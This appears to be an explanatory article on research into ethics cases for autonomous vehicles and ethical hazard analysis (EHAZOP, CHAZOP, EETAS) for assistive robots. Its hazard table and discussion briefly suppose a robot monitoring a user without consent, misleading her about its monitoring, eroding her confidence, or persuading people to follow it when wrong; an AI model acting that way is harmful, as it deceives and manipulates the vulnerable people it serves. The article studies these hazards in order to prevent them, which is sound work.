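A manuscript of the article, *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, shows other changes. It covers only vehicles that perform the whole driving task. It does not recommend a set of ethical principles, but it assumes that developers comply with the UK Human Rights Act or another country's implementation of the European Convention on Human Rights. This assumption limits the ethical principles around which a manufacturer could build a case.

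Menon and Alexander also suggest in the manuscript that the people most likely to think self-driving cars safer than human drivers are also those most likely to bear a greater share of the risk, because they have less economic power. The developers of a fully autonomous car could be responsible for nearly all the risk from its driving decisions without being personally exposed to it, whereas human drivers are in the car when they make a mistake.

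Other researchers had used formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, to check whether machines followed an ethical policy. Menon and Alexander valued this work but considered the method impractical for an entire car. They also pointed out that such a proof cannot show whether the specification is wrong.

### Is the stated ethics right?

An ethics case has much the same weakness. Even a complete one shows only that a car's behaviour matches the ethics its developers stated. If the developers of Design X stated that adults matter more than children, they could produce excellent evidence for C1 and D1.

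Menon and Alexander's main safeguard is B1, which requires the stated ethics to be compatible with the norms of the community where people will use the car. The car need not behave exactly as human drivers do, but its developers must identify and justify the differences. B1 would probably rule out Design X, since few communities would accept a car that made the roads more dangerous for children. It gives less protection when the norm is unfair or self-interested. The 2019 manuscript cites research in which potential customers preferred cars that put their own passengers first, and a manufacturer could present such a preference as a social norm even though it would put pedestrians at greater risk.

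Menon and Alexander also wanted developers to be open about how they balance risks so that the people affected could consent, and they suggested that an explanation of a car's ethical behaviour might form part of its certification. A buyer who reads the explanation can choose another car, but publishing it does not secure the consent of a child crossing the road. Transparency is more useful for exposing bad decisions. If Design X's maker had to publish its risk profile and expected deaths by age group, parents and regulators could object before the car went on sale.

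In their 2018 paper, Menon and Alexander also set aside systems that keep learning in use, which they assumed would not be feasible in the near future. The evidence for D1 describes such a car as it left the factory, but the car may since have learned to behave differently. In the same year, Alexander and colleagues listed harmful behaviour by such systems among the problems that might have no solution. The 2022 assurance objectives address changes after deployment, requiring developers to prevent inappropriate adaptations and to show that the system behaves appropriately before, during and after each change. An ethics case for a car that learns in use would need similar evidence about the car's ethics.

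Menon and Alexander also left open how much confidence in an ethics case is enough. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club, their 2017 paper included a further principle, that the rigour of the ethical work should match the system's contribution to risk. In 2018 they put proportionality outside the scope of their work and called for more research. Menon's earlier idea of being as confident as reasonably practicable could have been a starting point, although applying it would still require a way to measure confidence in an ethical claim.

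Zoë Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues (2023) handled the choice of ethics differently in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, which cites Menon and Alexander's work. They based their argument on four principles: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for human autonomy, with transparency as a supporting principle. They illustrated it with a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre.

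The maker of Design X would find this argument harder to make. Menon and Alexander would let it propose its own ethics, subject to human rights law and local norms. Porter and colleagues would require it to argue that the benefits and risks are shared fairly among everyone affected, including the children. But developers and regulators must first accept the four principles, and they may still disagree about what justice requires. Someone could defend Design Y by arguing that both groups should gain equally, or Design Z by arguing that both should end up with equal numbers of deaths.

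## Finding ethical hazards in assistive robots

An ethics case requires developers to find and reduce conflicts between a machine's behaviour and its stated ethics. At Hertfordshire, Menon has worked on ways to anticipate these conflicts in assistive robots, which help people with daily living, care or rehabilitation. Her main collaborators have been Patrick Holthaus, who studies human-robot interaction at Hertfordshire, and Austen Rainer, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast.

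### Manners and safety

This line of work began with SocCred, a safety project that ran from February to June 2019. The University of Hertfordshire says the project started from the problem that a robot may have to behave in a socially inappropriate way to satisfy a safety requirement. For example, it may have to interrupt a private conversation to say that the oven is on. *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* (Menon and Holthaus, 2019) introduced the term "social credibility" for a robot's social effectiveness and discussed how a robot might gain or lose it.

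A robot's social credibility matters for safety because its warnings only work if people act on them. In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance* (2019), Holthaus, Menon and their colleague Farshid Amirabdollahian tested whether people respond less to a rude robot. They asked 30 people to solve Sudoku puzzles in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a four-bedroom home used for experiments. A mobile robot interrupted each person four times, warning them once about the oven, twice about power sockets left on in the kitchen, and once about a second robot overheating in the bedroom.

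For half the participants, the robot kept a comfortable distance, approached from the front and said "Excuse me?" For the other half, it passed too close, came up from behind with its head down and said "Hey!" It greeted this group with "Another one, then." Both groups heard identically worded warnings.

People with the polite robot tended to respond more often, especially to the second warning about the sockets, when fewer people overall got up. Some people with the rude robot got up, looked at the hazard and left it alone. When people in this group did switch off the sockets, they took longer on average. The two groups gave the hazards similar danger ratings. Holthaus and colleagues suggested that people may have liked the polite robot more or trusted its judgement over their own. The similar ratings fit the first explanation slightly better.

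None of these differences was statistically significant. The experimenters also changed five aspects of the robot's behaviour at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. They wrote that the polite robot scored better on every item of the questionnaires about its character, but in their own figures the rude one scored slightly higher on warmth, 2.79 to 2.70.

If the effect is real, it creates an ethical problem as well as a safety benefit. A robot that can persuade people to switch off an oven by being polite could also persuade them to do what it says when it is wrong.

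### A game about trade-offs

Menon's next project, EETAS (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems), is a team game for finding out how people want a robot to balance conflicting ethical principles. She developed it with Silvio Carta, a design researcher, and Frank Förster, a computer scientist, both then at Hertfordshire.

*EETAS* (Menon, Carta and Förster, 2022) sets out the rules of a team exercise. The developers describe their robot in plain language, and each team of four to ten people receives cards with principles such as "system obeys human commands" and "system promotes human long-term health". The team invents a scene in which two principles conflict. In one example, a user tells the robot not to remind her about her medication today because she does not want to take it. Teams then swap scenes and earn points for naming conditions under which they would accept more than one balance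 between the principles. They might let the robot stay silent about vitamins but not about insulin. While they talk, they can slide bars through a solid block to show how much weight they give each principle.

Fewer than 20 people tried the game in a pilot at the university. On a scale from 0 to 5, players without a robotics background rated their understanding of the trade-offs at 2.6 before the game and 3.8 afterwards, while the ratings of those with one rose from 3.4 to 4.2. The pilot relied on these self-ratings and had no comparison group. The players were also not typical of the public, since 93 per cent had a background in design. They used the block for 45 per cent of the time they spent inventing scenes, but hardly at all when discussing the other team's scenes.

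A follow-up paper, *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots* (Menon, Carta and colleagues, 2023), reported this pilot again alongside a second study, on which Holthaus also worked. The researchers were concerned that people who volunteer for technology trials tend to be young, educated and enthusiastic, whereas users of assistive robots are likely to be old or frail. They therefore made an online version, DEETAS, for people who cannot or will not attend a workshop. Each person watches short films of a robot and moves the bars on a screen. In one film, the robot gives two people drinks of different sizes and announces in front of both that their bodies need different amounts of calories.

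This study again had fewer than 20 participants. Four-fifths found the tool easy to use, although half had to guess how it worked at first. The study tested only whether people could operate the tool. The participants had no background in design or robotics, but they were contacts of the research team, so it is still unknown whether DEETAS reaches people who avoid workshops.

EETAS already had guide words modelled on HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, but there was no time to use them in the pilot. A scene with an ethical hazard but no conflict between principles did not count in the game. In their next method, Menon and her colleagues kept the idea of guide words but looked for ethical hazards rather than conflicts between principles.

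### From HAZOP to EHAZOP

In a HAZOP, a team works through a design one part at a time. For the stairlift, the team might start with the climb and agree that the chair is meant to go up at 0.1 metres a second while the rider holds the button. It then picks one property, such as the chair's movement, and applies each guide word to it. NO means the chair does not move, MORE means it moves too fast, and REVERSE means it goes down when the rider wants to go up.

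The team asks whether each deviation could really happen and what might cause it. For example, REVERSE could happen if somebody crossed two wires during a repair. The team then works out the consequences, such as a fall at the bottom of the stairs, and checks whether the design already has adequate protection. If not, it assigns somebody to deal with the problem. It records all this and goes on to the next guide word, then the next property, then the next part of the design.

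*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the HAZOP procedure to ethical hazards. Its biggest change is to define a deviation as behaviour that differs from what the user expects, rather than from what the designers intended. A robot that works exactly as its designers intended can therefore still present an ethical hazard if the user expected something else.

The 2024 version has seven guide words: MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, IN ADDITION and NEVER. Participants apply them to the robot's functions, alone or in combination with its physical design or its autonomy. They might ask, "What if the robot did this earlier than the user expects?" or "What if it had less autonomy than the user expects?"

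Menon and colleagues tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. They imagined three functions for it: reminding the user to take medication, suggesting stretches when the user has not moved for a while, and responding to loneliness. To respond to loneliness, Ari would monitor the user's activity and facial expression, and offer to set up a video call with a relative when it detected that she may be lonely.

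In an ordinary HAZOP of that function, MORE might mean that Ari offers too many calls. If it correctly detects loneliness and offers one call, it has not deviated from the design at all. The EHAZOP participants found eleven hazards in the same function, including these:

| Guide word | Scenario | Ethical hazard |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | The user never agreed to the monitoring, or has forgotten about it | Lack of informed consent |
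| MORE | She loses the ability to set up calls herself | Loss of human autonomy |
| MORE | She begins to see her own facial expressions as a problem | Dehumanisation |
| MORE | Ari's prompts make her doubt her own feelings | Erosion of confidence |
| MORE, with autonomy | She believes Ari is monitoring her when it is not | Deception |
| OPPOSITE | Her culture values periods of seclusion, but Ari encourages company | Lack of respect for cultural diversity |
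| OPPOSITE | She comes to see company as a remedy for feeling bad, not a pleasure | Lack of associative control |

The participants recorded 21 hazards across Ari's physical design and the two functions they had time for. They counted the same kind of hazard again when it arose in a different way. Erosion of confidence and lack of associative control were missing from BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design. For the MORE guide word, most participants thought they could have found the simpler hazards, such as lack of privacy, without EHAZOP, but probably not robot addiction, dehumanisation or erosion of confidence.

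However, the five participants were the paper's authors. Menon and colleagues acknowledged that this might have introduced biases. People who have just designed a method for finding hazards are likely to be good at using it and inclined to think it worked.

### Stories as a way in

To take part in an EHAZOP, members of the public need a description of the robot that they can understand. Menon and Rainer had already studied how engineers' descriptions go wrong. For *Stories and narratives in safety engineering* (2021), they showed professional writers a well-known engineering story, the Byzantine Generals Problem. Several generals camp outside an enemy city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The story represents a computer system whose parts must agree even when some of them send false information.

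The writers misunderstood the Byzantine Generals problem. They assumed that the loyal generals wanted to capture the city, whereas the engineering problem is only about reaching agreement. They also thought that generals who could not agree would continue the siege, which seemed a reasonable alternative, but in a safety-critical system failure to agree may be catastrophic. Menon and Rainer suggested that "Byzantine Diplomats" might have caused less confusion. They recommended that a story should model the problem accurately, avoid stereotypes that readers may misunderstand, and stay separate from the engineering solution.

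Rainer, Menon and Gibb (2023), in *The Language of Risks and the Risks of Language*, extended this to individual words and sentences, which can obscure or exaggerate a risk. For example, "offers to set up a video call" makes Ari's function sound much kinder than "watches the user's face all day", which describes part of the same function.

CHAZOP, or creative HAZOP, is a method for improving such descriptions. Participants apply guide words to a text's plot, setting, characters, theme, structure and point of view. Suppose a developer writes this about the loneliness function: "Joan is sitting quietly after lunch. Ari notices that she is lonely and offers to call her son. Joan is delighted."

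A reader who applies NEVER to the plot might point out that the text never explains how Ari noticed. The developer would then have to add that Ari's camera had followed Joan's face since breakfast. Another reader might apply TOO MUCH to the theme and object that, by writing "delighted", the developer is telling everyone to approve. Applying DIFFERENT to the point of view might lead to a version told by the son, who is at work and has just received his third call of the day. An EHAZOP team with the revised text would quickly find the privacy hazard, and might also notice that the robot affects people other than Joan.

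Menon and her colleagues have tested CHAZOP on fiction but have not yet published a test on a description of a robot. In their two workshops, at an arts centre in Belfast, professional and amateur writers applied it to their own work. Each piece was about 5,000 words long and took the group about an hour. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) reports that eleven people took part and that between 82 and 90 per cent agreed the method helped their creativity. The participants expected it to help beginners more than experienced writers, which is encouraging, since few robot developers write fiction. But unlike a fiction writer, who may want to keep a reader guessing, a developer should describe a robot clearly.

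### The school workshop

*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) presented EHAZOP and CHAZOP as members of one family of methods. Its authors included Gabriella Lakatos, who had worked on the 2024 study, and Sílvia Moros, both of Hertfordshire. One of the article's two EHAZOP workshops involved five university researchers and Ari, and appears to be the 2024 session in which the authors were the participants. The other was apparently the first test on outsiders. Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school in Hatfield spent half a day looking for hazards in Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot, using the same three functions.

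The combined list from the two workshops has 16 entries. Three are kinds of hazard missing from BS 8611: the two from 2024 and "cultural flattening", in which a user starts to believe that the robot's prompts represent a culture she ought to join, and gradually loses touch with her own. The abstract of the researchers' 2024 paper already mentions a similar idea, "culture flattening".

Both groups noticed that the robot might not respect cultures that value stillness or silence, but the pupils noticed it sooner. Menon and colleagues attributed this partly to the participants' different backgrounds. Among the pupils who answered the question, 75 per cent thought that they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. These hazards were dehumanisation, cultural flattening and lack of privacy. The researchers had considered lack of privacy easy to spot, so the guide words may be most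 useful to people new to the subject.

Neither workshop compared EHAZOP with an ordinary HAZOP, or with a group that simply discussed the robot for the same length of time. The second comparison would be especially useful because participants said the most valuable part was the discussion that followed the guide words. Menon and colleagues also recommended that the facilitator mainly take notes later in a session. The guide words may have made that discussion possible, or any interested group discussing the robot might have found much the same hazards.

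Nobody checked that the hazards were real, either. To find out whether Ari would erode a user's confidence in her own feelings, researchers would have to follow people who lived with such a robot for months. The list also omits how likely or serious each hazard is, which a developer would need to know to decide which hazards to address first. The pupils ranked the three functions by how ethically hazardous they seemed, but the article does not give the result.

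Menon and colleagues described the results as a proof of concept. They acknowledged that the workshops were small, that participants had time to use only some of the guide words, and that the scenarios were deliberately simple. Industrial robots may be harder to analyse with this method because few outsiders understand what they do. The guide words also need more work, and the researchers proposed comparing them with words based on known ethical weaknesses. The list has varied between sources. The 2025 article adds DIFFERENT to the seven words from 2024, while Rainer's website, Stories and Computing, lists ten.

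They plan a workshop that applies both methods to one robot, from the first description to the final list of hazards. In 2024 they also proposed comparing EHAZOP with other ethical analysis techniques and trying it on Kaspar, a social robot that researchers have studied as a way to help children with autism.

### Explaining the robot to its users

Several hazards arise because users do not know how the robot works. The 2024 participants pointed out that people might expect Ari's cameras and microphones to be behind its "eyes" and "ears", or its arms to lift more than they can. A clear explanation would correct both mistakes.

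Menon also argues publicly for explanation and describes herself as a "pro explainer of AI". In 2025, the podcast Robot Talk introduced its interview with her as a conversation about "designing home assistance robots with ethics in mind".

Explaining an assistive robot once, on the day of delivery, will often not be enough. A user with dementia may agree to the monitoring and forget about it within a week, so the robot would have to keep reminding her. Explanation is also less effective against hazards such as erosion of confidence. Joan may know exactly how Ari infers loneliness from her face and still begin to wonder, after the tenth offer of a call, whether it is right.
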